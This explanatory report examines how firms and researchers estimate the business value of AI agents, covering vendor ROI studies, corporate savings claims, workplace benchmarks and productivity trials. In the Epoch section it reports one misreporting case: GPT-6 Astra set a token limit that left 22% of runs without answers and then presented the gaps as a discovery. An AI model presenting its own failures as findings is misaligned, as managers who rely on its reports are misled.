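The paper's results are weak evidence of which agents are worth the money, because no agent did any work. AlShikh and colleagues simulated 3,000 tasks, 750 for each of four agent designs, by drawing random numbers around averages they had set for each design after reading the literature and consulting experts. They then calculated the business results from these numbers. In marketing, the reported increase in conversion rate is exactly 12 times the share of tasks completed for all four designs. A design that completes 93% of its tasks is therefore credited with raising conversions by 11.16 percentage points, although no customers were involved. The ratio is nearly constant in the other four fields too. The ROI ranking thus largely restates the researchers' assumptions about each design's performance and cost. They acknowledge that their findings need testing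 with real agents.

The ranking is also wrong by the paper's own data. The text gives first place to a "hybrid" design, which switches between reasoning and using tools. Averaged over the five fields, the hybrid's BIE is 35.8, slightly below the 36.1 of a cheaper design that relies mainly on tools. But the hybrid produces the larger net gain, about $52,400 against $50,600. A ratio can favour the cheaper agent even when a slightly more expensive one would leave the firm with more money. If connecting either agent to the firm's systems added a fixed cost of $20,000, the BIE of both would fall to about 2.5 and the hybrid would move narrowly ahead.

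### Studies that vendors commission

A buyer who doesn't want to build a financial model can often find one on the vendor's website. A well-known format is the Total Economic Impact (TEI) study, which the vendor pays for and consultants at the research firm Forrester carry out. For a 2024 study of Dynamics 365 Customer Insights, a Microsoft product for managing customer data, Forrester (2024) interviewed five representatives of organisations that used it. Forrester then designed an imaginary "composite organisation" based on theirs, built a financial model of it, and adjusted the model for risks the interviewees had raised. The steps are much the same for other products, such as the database kdb, for which Forrester (2022) interviewed four people.

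The Total Economic Impact (TEI) model covers benefits, costs, risks and flexibility (the value of being able to do more with the product later). Counting costs makes a TEI study more useful than a typical customer testimonial. The interviewees have used the product at work, and when the model is published, buyers can replace the composite company's wages and volumes with their own.

The weakness is that the interviewees are unlikely to be representative. The vendor usually supplies their names, and few vendors would suggest an unhappy customer. Even an impartial selection of current users would miss the organisations that tried the product and gave it up. Suppose a vendor's 100 customers all spend the same amount, and 20 earn an ROI of 200% while the other 80 lose half of what they spent. The average ROI is zero, but a composite built from five of the satisfied customers would show 200%,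 even if all five answered every question accurately.

Risk adjustment, which typically means reducing the estimated benefits and raising the estimated costs by some percentage, doesn't solve this. In the example of the 1,000 workers, cutting the $5.52 million gain by 15% and raising the cost by 10% still leaves an ROI of 255%. An adjustment of that size suits a firm that is slightly unsure of its numbers, but it is far too small if half the workers never open the software.

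Forrester promotes TEI studies to vendors as a way to win sales. On its website, it tells them that 65% of decision-makers distrust vendors' content, and advertises an increase from 1% to 2.5% in the share of leads that become sales. It also commissioned a TEI study of its own TEI service, which lists profit from new sales leads as the first benefit (Forrester, 2022). This doesn't mean that the interviews are dishonest, but a vendor is unlikely to pay for a study that would put buyers off, so the published ROI is best read as what a successful customer might achieve. A buyer can learn more by asking the vendor how many customers stopped using the product within a year, and why.

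### How IBM and JPMorgan arrive at their figures

IBM puts its savings at $4.5 billion a year. The figure comes from Client Zero, a programme in which the company uses its own AI products before selling them to clients. Futurum Research's *IBM as Client Zero* (2026) describes the results. IBM commissioned the study and supplied material for it, but Futurum kept editorial control. The $4.5 billion is a run rate, which is IBM's current pace of saving expressed as a yearly amount. IBM's finance chief, James Kavanaugh, said the original goal was $2 billion by the end of 2024, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

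Only a small part of the $4.5 billion total has a published dollar breakdown. Futurum Research lists more than $600 million from cheaper infrastructure and about $191 million from customer support, which together make up roughly 18% of the total if the infrastructure saving recurs every year. Human resources cut its operating costs by 40%, but the study doesn't give the amount in dollars.

The largest listed item appears to have little to do with agents. *Transforming IT*, from Apptio, a software company that IBM owns, attributes a 30% saving on infrastructure to bringing hosting in-house and moving applications to a mix of private and public cloud. IBM also eliminated thousands of third-party applications during the same years. IBM's *Productivity with AI and innovation* credits "AI and other technologies", and its *Unlocking USD 4.5 billion+ in productivity* names hybrid cloud, automation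 and consulting expertise alongside AI. People who quote the $4.5 billion as the return on AI agents claim more than IBM does.

The HR agent, AskHR, is a better test. According to Futurum Research, it handles about 16 million enquiries a year and settles 94% of them, or about 15 million, without a human. Multiplying those 15 million by the old cost of a call to HR would overstate the saving. IBM has about 270,000 employees, so they make an average of 59 enquiries each, and many would surely have looked up the answer themselves or done without it if they'd had to phone someone. The change in staffing is more informative. SiliconANGLE reports that agents have replaced 200 HR roles. At an assumed $150,000 per role, that saves $30 million a year, a worthwhile sum but less than 1% of $4.5 billion.

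Futurum's study also gives no total cost for Client Zero, so nobody outside IBM can calculate an ROI. IBM reinvests the savings in further projects, which makes them even harder to find in its profits. The $4.5 billion is a reasonable estimate of what a large reorganisation saved, with AI as one part of it.

JPMorgan has published both a cost and a benefit for its AI. Maricic recounts that in June 2025 Dimon said the bank got "benefits around $2 billion to pay for the $2 billion" it spent on AI. In October, Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Dimon Says AI Cost Savings Now Match Money Spent* (2025) called the benefits savings, though the two words mean different things. At the February 2026 meeting, Dimon explained that the bank calculates a net present value for AI projects, and that some of these values come from added revenue, some from avoided costs and some from lower risk and fraud. Only part of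 such a total would show up as lower spending.

The bank's $2 billion of benefits on $2 billion of spending gives an ROI of zero, which is too harsh a measure of its AI projects. This year's benefits come largely from projects that the bank paid for in earlier years, and much of this year's spending will produce benefits later, if at all. A bank that is rapidly expanding its AI programme can therefore have a poor ratio even if its projects are good. To judge the projects, an outsider would need the costs and benefits of those started each year, tracked over time.

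The amounts are also small relative to the bank's total expenses. JPMorganChase expected to spend about $105 billion in 2026, so $2 billion is less than 2% of the total. Barnum reported about $600 million of efficiencies within the $19.8 billion technology budget. He said that "some" were related to AI and that the efficiencies let the bank invest more than it otherwise could. An investor would not see the saving in total expenses, which were expected to rise by $9 billion.

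A department's payroll savings from job cuts can overstate what the whole organisation saves. The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs* reports reductions of that size in some divisions of Dimon's bank, but Dimon had said in February that the bank offered other jobs to people displaced by AI. When a worker moves to another department, the first department's payroll falls, but the bank saves money only if the worker fills a vacancy for which it would otherwise have hired someone.

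Most of the value probably comes from a few projects. JPMorgan's CEO, Jamie Dimon, put 50 or 60 of the bank's about 1,000 uses of AI in the "significant" category, according to Banking Dive. If that is right, the average value of all 1,000 would be of very little help to a manager deciding whether to fund the next one.

Bank of America's figures look better. In September 2026 its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said that 130 to 140 AI projects had cost $400 million and produced $800 million in benefits, an ROI of 100%. Neither bank has published the list of costs and benefits behind its numbers, so we can't tell whether Bank of America invests more wisely or just counts more benefits or fewer costs.

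Companies are more cautious about valuing AI on earnings calls, where analysts can press them for details. Maricic, who runs a business that helps financial firms reduce their AI costs, reviewed 919 calls by 60 large financial companies since January 2023. Only S&P Global gave a specific dollar figure for what AI had saved or earned it, about $9 million a year from a transcription tool. Analysts asked for such a figure 29 times without getting one. In October 2025, JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, told analysts that AI savings were "hard to prove". The same month, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on television that they were $2 billion. The two statements can both be sincere, because Dimon was giving an internal estimate and Barnum was describing what it would take to convince a sceptic.

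### What early adopters count now

Several companies that adopted agents early have changed what they measure. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) draws on interviews with executives at four companies that ranked highly for their use of agents in a Fortune survey. Kyndryl, which runs computer systems for other companies, spent its first year counting agents. Its chief information officer, Kim Basile, said that this "wasn't telling me the true story", and the company now looks at whole business processes. Salesforce, which sells agents, cut the number it used internally from hundreds to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. Executives at both companies said they didn't know how many of their workflows now involved agents, but that number wouldn't measure the agents' value.

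Freeport-McMoRan, a mining company, sets separate KPIs for each process it gives to agents, so that it is "not kidding" itself, according to its chief information officer, Bert Odinet. It mainly uses agents for sales invoices, which are complicated because the price of a load depends on the by-products in it. In six months, agents processed invoices worth about $500 million for one line of products. That is the value of the invoices, not the saving, which Odinet called significant without giving a figure. With so much money invoiced, more accurate billing could be worth more than the clerks' time saved. If agents corrected underbilling equal to 0.1% of the total, for example, Freeport would gain $500,000 in six months, and it would lose as much if they introduced errors of the same size in customers' favour.

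Lazzaro reports that when Adobe rebuilt its internal help desk around agents, it considered more than how many tickets they closed and how fast. Toni Vanwinkle, who helps lead Adobe's work on AI, asks what the saved time led to, such as whether a salesperson sold faster or won a client. This is a stricter standard than a count of hours, such as the 5,000 that Adobe's finance department reported. It is also harder to meet, because the salesperson might have won the client without the agent's help.

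## What does a benchmark score say about an agent's value to a business?

A firm that has not yet deployed an agent has no savings to measure, so it often has to choose between agents by their benchmark scores. A score of 90% can be used as the success rate in a cost calculation only if the firm's tasks, instructions and standards match the benchmark's, and they rarely do.

*Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* separates three levels of evaluation:

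| Level | Question | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | Does the agent reach a result that an outsider can check? | Full and partial completion, recovery from errors |
| System efficiency | What does the agent use up on the way? | Time, memory, tokens, money, retries |
| Organisational value | Does the work improve after subtracting every cost of setting up and controlling the agent? | Supervision, rework, maintenance, quality of service, expected harm from errors |

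Benchmarks measure technical capability, and some also report time or cost. Return on investment concerns value to the organisation, which nobody can measure without a real workplace.

### What researchers have measured

A review of 84 papers by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues gives a rough idea of how seldom researchers assess organisational value. The team searched Google Scholar and the research paper server arXiv for terms such as "AI agents" combined with "evaluation", "benchmark" or "metric". Two reviewers screened 138 papers, agreed on 85% of them, and left the rest to a third reviewer. The team then recorded whether each of the 84 qualifying papers used each of four kinds of metric: technical, human-centred (such as trust and ease of use), safety and economic.

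The 30% figure for papers with an economic metric is generous because it includes papers that reported only time saved or a business indicator from a simulation, as well as those that reported a return on investment. Only 5% of papers followed an agent over time. However, the search terms favoured papers about benchmarks, and an economist studying changes in a company's costs may never use the word "metric". The review therefore describes the habits of AI researchers better than it describes all the evidence on agents.

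Some of the review's percentages can't be right if every paper is either academic or industry, because each overall share would then have to lie between the shares for the two groups. The review finds technical metrics in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, but only 83% of papers overall. It finds human-centred metrics in 34% and 57%, but only 30% overall. A third group of papers with lower shares could explain this, or the researchers may have miscounted. The economic figures, 14% for academic papers and 39% for industry papers, are compatible with the overall figure of 30%, but only if nearly two-thirds of the papers came from industry. Errors of this size probably wouldn't eliminate the gap between the overall shares for technical metrics (83%) and economic metrics (30%).

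The review's claims about money deserve less trust. It states that realised returns are often less than 25% of forecasts, and that the projected ROI of healthcare systems drops by 70–80% when problems surface after deployment. Neither figure comes from the 84 papers. For the first, the review cites a McKinsey report, *The economic potential of generative AI*, whose title suggests estimates of potential value rather than measurements of realised returns. For the second, it cites a news article about health systems' plans for 2025, but the reference list dates that article to February 2016. It would be better to find the underlying data before quoting either figure.

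Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a broader score, a weighted average of technical, human-centred, temporal and contextual results, with suggested weights of 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25. Measuring all four is sensible, but the average is a poor guide for a buyer. An agent that every employee refuses to use could score zero on the human-centred part and still reach 0.75 overall, even though it would earn the firm nothing. An agent's value depends on the product of its success, adoption and usefulness, so if any of these is zero, the value is zero.

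### Which work the benchmarks cover

A benchmark score can mislead a buyer because the test tasks come from a different line of work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the jobs Americans do. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to categories in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, then compared the results with official employment and pay figures. Human annotators checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

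Benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Management work is an estimated 88% digital, so agents could in principle do much of it, but it accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%, while architecture and engineering work is 71% digital and accounts for 0.7%. The skills tested are similarly concentrated in getting information and working with computers. Benchmarks rarely test dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

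Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience. A programmer can write a test that shows within seconds whether code works, but nobody has such a test for a decision to close a branch office. Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't much widen the range of work a benchmark covers. WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks, has 16,833 tasks and includes work from 26% of the job families in O\*NET, while OpenAI's GDPval includes work from 48% with only 220 tasks.

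How much the mismatch between benchmark tasks and the wider economy matters depends on what the reader wants from a benchmark. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that matching tests to the whole economy is a mistake, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the few sectors where the best models bring a high return. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. This selection is a reasonable way to follow the progress of the strongest models, but an insurer choosing an agent for disputed claims would learn little from it, and not much more from a benchmark that mirrored the American workforce. The insurer needs to test agents on a sample of its own disputed claims.

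### From a test task to a day's work

Even a task from the right occupation changes when it becomes a test. Benchmark designers prefer unambiguous instructions so that they can mark answers fairly, but business requests are vaguer. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *AlphaEval* with companies, including one that handles clinical trial data. That company first asked for help with "converting Word documents to JSON", a format for structured data. Meetings revealed that the agent would have to identify the phases of a trial, extract the rules that trigger each patient visit, match them to fields in a form and check the result against several constraints. An agent could do the conversion perfectly and still be of no use to the company.

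Employees also know things that aren't in any document, such as which supplier the firm is quarrelling with or what a client disliked last year. One AlphaEval task gives the agent 24 applications for an internship and asks it to pick six, partly on grounds such as "passion for cutting-edge technology". The score depends on how well the picks match the company's real interview decisions. If the company interviewed six people, choosing at random would score 25 out of 100 on average. The best score any agent achieved across the human-resources tasks was 39. The agents may be poor judges of applicants, or they may lack what the recruiters knew. The test also measures agreement with the recruiters, who may have chosen badly, and not how the interns turned out.

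Agents with the same average score can also differ in how consistently they succeed on each task. Suppose two agents both score 80% on a hundred tasks. The first always succeeds on the same 80 tasks and always fails on the other 20, while the second has an 80% chance of success on every task, every time. If all hundred tasks come up daily, the first agent gets 80 of them right on all five working days, and the second gets about 33 right on all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The firm can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but it has to check everything the second one does.

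Published results rarely show whether an agent would succeed on the same tasks each time a buyer ran it. Lu and colleagues ran their best agent three times and found that its overall score was stable to within about two points, but the results on many individual tasks could still have changed between runs and offset each other. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* has records of the same 23 prompts in two datasets. The outcome differed on eight prompts for one agent and ten for the other, and the records don't show whether the agents behaved differently or the assessor marked them differently.

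Benchmark scores also leave out the cost of checking the agent's work. Benchmark designers can compare the output with an answer key or an expert's finished work, but a firm uses an agent because it doesn't already have the answer or the finished work, so it has to check the output some other way.

### When a higher score starts to pay

Even if a score were a perfect estimate of success at the firm's own tasks, a rise in the score would not bring a proportional rise in value. An agent loses money below its break-even success rate, which for the invoice agent was 65% where an uncaught error costs $500 and 94% where it costs $5,000. With the same $40 clerk, $2 agent and $8 review, the saving per task changes like this:

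| Success rate | Saving if an error costs $500 | Saving if an error costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$13.00 | −$238.00 |
| 60% | −$4.40 | −$184.40 |
| 70% | $4.20 | −$130.80 |
| 90% | $21.40 | −$23.60 |
| 95% | $25.70 | $3.20 |
| 98% | $28.28 | $19.28 |

A sensible firm keeps its clerks when replacing them with an agent would lose money, so an improvement from 50% to 60% is worth nothing to either business. An improvement from 90% to 95% modestly increases the saving for the business with cheap errors. For the business with expensive errors, it makes the agent worth using, and a further improvement to 98% adds five times as much as the agent saves at 95%.

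This may be part of why years of rising scores have had so little visible effect on company accounts. It also suggests that the lack of profit so far is weak evidence about the next few years. Firms don't use an agent that is below the threshold, so a firm whose agent falls just short looks the same as one whose agent is hopeless.

### Benchmarks built from paid work

Several groups have tried to narrow the gap by building tests from professional work. GDPval uses tasks from experts in occupations that contribute heavily to GDP. The Remote Labor Index, co-created by the data company Scale AI, takes its projects from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses projects that professionals had already completed, in fields from manufacturing to law. AlphaEval takes its tasks from seven companies that use agents in their core business.

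| Benchmark | Tasks | Judged by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | Human experts | Experts 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast with GPT-5, after review (2025 model) |
| Remote Labor Index | About 250 | Human experts | Best agent completed 2.5% (October 2025) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490, of which 150 are public | Mostly automatic checks | Best agent fully passed 24% (mid-2026 models) |
| AlphaEval | 94 | Automatic checks and an AI judge | Best agent scored 64 out of 100 (early-2026 models) |

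Stronger models have come out since all of these results, so none of them shows the limit of what agents can do in December 2026. The Remote Labor Index figure is more than a year old and is best treated as historical. At the index's launch, the top agent, Manus, earned a notional $1,720. Scale AI found that 45.6% of failed submissions were below the standard a client would accept, and that 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos or empty folders. The index measures whether an agent can replace a freelancer on a whole project, which is close to what a client would want to know. It gives no credit for a half-finished project, even though a freelancer might save hours by starting from one.

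Of the four, Agents' Last Exam shows most clearly how much a score depends on the choice of tasks. OpenAI's Codex, running the GPT-5.5 model, solves 82% of Terminal-Bench, a well-known set of about a hundred tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. In Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues gave it 105 professional tasks that can also be attempted by typing commands, and it passed 23.3%. When they classified another agent's failures, they attributed about three-quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agents tended to improvise a script where a professional would have used specialist software.

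An agent's score also depends on the marking rule, so a vendor and a sceptic could accurately quote different scores from the same experiment. On the easiest group of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, Codex averaged 65% when partial credit counted and 38% when only a full pass did. On the hardest group, it averaged 11% and zero.

Sun and colleagues also publish what each agent spent, which varied much more than the scores. Claude Code with Anthropic's Fable 5 model passed 22.0% of the public tasks for about $2,400 in model fees. Cursor, a rival product, passed 20.4% with its own Composer 2.5 model for $87. A buyer who looked only at the ranking would pay 28 times as much for less than two extra percentage points. Those points might be worth the money where a failure is very expensive. However, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's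 newer Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

A benchmark score means little unless you know how hard the tasks are. The best model on GDPx scored 12% in November 2026. In September, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 led Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 75.5% on tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take people several hours. Both benchmarks include finance and law, but they use different tasks and marking methods. Those differences may be enough to explain the gap, although Mercor also has a commercial interest because it recruits experts to prepare such material for AI developers. Seeing only one of these scores could lead a bank's director to cut next year's intake of analysts or cancel the pilot, depending on which score it was.

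### What AlphaEval's $165,000 measures

Lu and colleagues used an AI model to estimate how long professionals would need for AlphaEval's 94 tasks, then corrected the estimates with experts. The total was 2,420 hours, worth $154,000 to $231,000, or about $64 to $95 an hour. To estimate each agent's value, they multiplied the value of the tasks in each field by the agent's score in that field. The best combination, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, had an estimated value of $110,000 to $165,000 in professional labour.

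This figure is a replacement cost, meaning what it would cost to hire people to do the same work. It would equal the firm's saving only if the firm would otherwise have hired them, could use the agent's output without changes, and paid nothing for the agent or for checking its work.

The wage can also be far less than what a firm stands to gain or lose from the task. In one group of AlphaEval tasks, the agent has to meet a set of purchasing requirements at the lowest cost, using a list of 2,000 circuit boards. Suppose a human buyer would need two days to do this, at a cost of $1,280 in wages ($80 an hour). If the agent finds a combination that is $3 cheaper per unit than the buyer's, and the firm makes 10,000 units, the firm gains $30,000 on top of any wages saved. If the agent picks a board that doesn't fit, the firm could lose as much. The wage-based estimate is $1,280 in either case, before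 multiplying by the score.

Another problem with multiplying by the score is that it treats a report that is 60% right as worth 60% of a good one. Suppose ten tasks would each cost $1,000 in wages. One agent does six perfectly and produces nothing usable on the other four, while a second agent gets every task 60% right. AlphaEval's method would value both at $6,000. A firm that can spot the failures does save $6,000 in wages with the first agent. It saves that much with the second only if somebody can finish each draft for $400. If finding and fixing the mistakes takes $900 of an expert's time per draft, the firm saves only $1,000.

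The dollar figures do help a firm choose between agents. Opus 4.6 running in Codex had a higher average score than Google's Gemini 3 Pro running in Claude Code, 53 against 51, but a slightly lower dollar value, because Gemini did better in the fields with the most expensive labour. A firm could replace Lu and colleagues' weights with its own mix of work and get a ranking that suits it better than any published average. It should also test the complete product, because Opus 4.6 scored 64 in Claude Code and 53 in Codex, a gap as large as many of those between models.

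### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks into one number. In the autumn of 2026, it also tested the leading models on its own staff's work. In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over.

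The leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call that "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The points the models missed also tended to be the hard ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a discovery about the models under test, so a manager who accepted the report would have been worse off than with no report.

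By November both companies had released newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the two models roughly tied on the Capabilities Index, but on Epoch's own tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models in that round met the standard for an employee. An employer choosing on the index alone would have had no reason to prefer either of the two leaders, but colleagues at Epoch would have had about twice as many points to correct in GPT-6.2 Astra's work as in Fable 5.2's.

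Fable 5.2 is not necessarily the better worker everywhere. In a set of 11 tasks, one task going from complete failure to complete success moves the average by nine points, and Epoch's work is unusual. A combined index can also hide opposite strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points behind it in software engineering. A firm that wants an agent for programming would do better to ignore the overall index.

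Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, which is a real saving, but removing the task made the remaining test harder and lowered the average score. If other testers also drop tasks that agents can do, scores on workplace tasks could stay flat while agents take over more of the work.

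### What benchmarks are good for

Despite these weaknesses, benchmarks are still useful to buyers. Running the best agent on the public part of Agents' Last Exam cost only about $570 in model fees. The best agent on AlphaEval took an average of 14 minutes per task, or about 22 hours of running time for all 94 tasks, while a live trial can take months and exposes customers to the agent's mistakes. Every agent also faces the same tasks, so none can score higher because it had easier customers.

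That makes benchmarks a good way to track changes from one model to the next. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Dividing time by success rate gives about 55 minutes per completed task for Astra and 114 for Sol. These are the vendor's own figures, and the time saved is worth money only if someone is waiting for the result, but they are reason enough for an existing customer to try the upgrade.

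Benchmarks are most reliable for ruling agents out. Clean instructions and free checking usually make an agent look better than it would in real work, so one that fails half of a fair test in the firm's own field is unlikely to do better with crooked scans and missing files. A high score is much weaker evidence that an agent will do well. Developers sometimes train models towards well-known tests, which is why Sun and colleagues keep about 90% of their tasks private. The tests can also be faulty. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. The surest check is to try the same agent on both test tasks and real customers, as researchers have done with a sales agent and live shoppers.

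A firm can get much of the benefit by building a small test from its own past cases. Even companies that sell AI products often lack such a test. In Lu and colleagues' survey of 27 of these companies, 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model improved their product, and a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging it.

Fifty old invoices with known answers would be enough to reject a bad agent. If it gets 25 right, its true success rate is probably between 36% and 64%, which is below the 65% that the business with $500 errors needs to break even. If it gets 45 right, the true rate is probably between 78% and 97%. That business can go ahead with a trial, but the one with $5,000 errors needs 94% and still can't tell whether the agent is good enough. Telling 90% from 94% takes at least 200 cases, and more if the expensive failures are rare.

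## How can a firm tell what the agent caused?

Once an agent is handling real cases, a firm can measure what happened, but it has to estimate what would have happened without the agent. It might base that estimate on employees' opinions, last year's figures or the results of a team that has no agent. The easy estimates are often badly wrong, and some get the direction of the effect wrong.

### Asking the people who use it

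The easiest method is to ask workers how much time the agent saves them. JPMorganChase got its figure of four hours a week this way. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of such answers, a trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems.

In one experiment, 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

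| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| The developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged the difference AI made, even after many hours of using it. Screen recordings show that when they could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output.

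The slowdown is poor evidence about agents in December 2026, because the tools date from the first half of 2025 and the developers knew their large, mature projects unusually well. People also sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) cites an earlier trial in which developers completed a small standard exercise 56% faster with AI but estimated their gain at about 35%. A firm therefore can't correct its survey by subtracting a fixed percentage.

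METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the experiment had problems because more developers refused to work without AI. METR (2026) estimated that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and that 47 new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals (the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data) run from −38% to +9% and from −15% to +9%, so neither result rules out zero effect.

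The true saving was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Including such tasks would have raised the average saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. A participant in the first trial also recalls, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

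Doctors' estimates are not much better than programmers'. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues, 2026) studied physicians in San Francisco who had adopted an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Of the 252 who answered a survey, 86.5% thought the scribe had reduced their documentation time, but their answers did not track the change in the computer logs. A physician whose time had not changed had a 31% predicted chance of reporting a significant decrease. For one who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, the chance was only 42.5%.

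Average documentation time did fall, so the physicians were right as a group, but their answers were little help in identifying who had saved time. The researchers suggest that no longer having to remember the whole conversation may feel like saving time. That relief benefits the physician, but it doesn't free up time to see another patient.

Surveys also tend to measure speed, but the firm needs to know about value. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard of little value that would have taken days without AI.

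### Before and after

Many firms ignore opinions and compare their figures from before and after they deployed the agent. At the San Francisco medical centre, time spent on documentation fell 22%, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour. The scribe may well have caused most of that drop, but this comparison can't show how much of it would have happened anyway.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the agent's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. Clerks may have been getting faster already. If an accounts department switches its agent on just after the year-end rush, its queue will shrink whether or not the agent helps. Cases may become easier if, for example, a supplier with messy invoices leaves. In support centres, the agent itself changes which cases reach people. Staff also tend to work harder in the first weeks, while the tool is new and managers are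 watching.

Pilots add another bias because they often go to the best or keenest teams. When the University of Chicago's medical centre tried an AI scribe in 2024, it advertised the pilot by email and at meetings, and volunteers had to sit through an hour of training. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared the volunteers with non-users whose recorded characteristics were similar. This is clearly better than comparing them with all non-users, but hospital records don't show how keen people were to use the scribe. Choosing the worst team can also bias the result. If a manager gives the agent to a team that has just had a terrible quarter, the team will probably improve even if the agent doesn't help, because a more normal quarter usually follows.

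Comparing cases where staff used the agent with cases where they didn't can also mislead. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, physicians spent an average of 173 seconds on documentation during their shift when they used a scribe and 254 seconds when they did not. Adjusting for patient and visit characteristics reduced the gap from 81 seconds to about 73. But the physicians chose when to use the scribe, and if they tended to use it for patients with a simple story, some of the remaining gap would be due to the patients rather than the scribe.

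### Adding a comparison team

A team without the agent can show what else was going on. Suppose a team that gets an agent goes from 100 cases a week to 120, while a similar team without one goes from 100 to 112. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the second change from the first:

Effect = (120 − 100) − (112 − 100) = 8 cases a week

The other 12 cases are deadweight, because the team would have gained them without the agent. If an extra case is worth $30 and the agent costs $400 a week, using the before-and-after figure of 20 cases gives a profit of $200 a week, while using the corrected figure of 8 gives a loss of $160.

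The same correction reduces the measured benefit in some real studies. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review, includes a study of 3,442 physicians in which time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit among scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 among non-users. Subtracting the non-users' change reduces the apparent saving from 30 seconds per visit to about 12 seconds, or from ten minutes to four over a day of twenty patients.

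Difference-in-differences works only if both teams would have changed by the same amount without the agent. A firm can check whether the teams' results moved together in the months before deployment, though that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to. If the comparison team lost two experienced clerks in the month the agent was deployed, the method will overstate the agent's benefit.

When the teams differ in size, the result also depends on whether "the same amount" means the same number of cases or the same percentage. If the comparison team had gone from 200 cases to 224, its gain of 24 would exceed the treated team's 20, and the agent would appear to have reduced output by four cases a week. In percentage terms, the treated team would still have done better, growing 20% against 12%. The firm should decide which scale makes sense before it sees the results.

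### Letting chance decide

A randomised trial decides by lottery who or what gets the agent. If the groups are large, they will have similar proportions of keen clerks and of clerks with difficult suppliers, and they will also be alike in ways that nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between them is then due to the agent or to luck, and statisticians can calculate how big a difference luck would plausibly produce.

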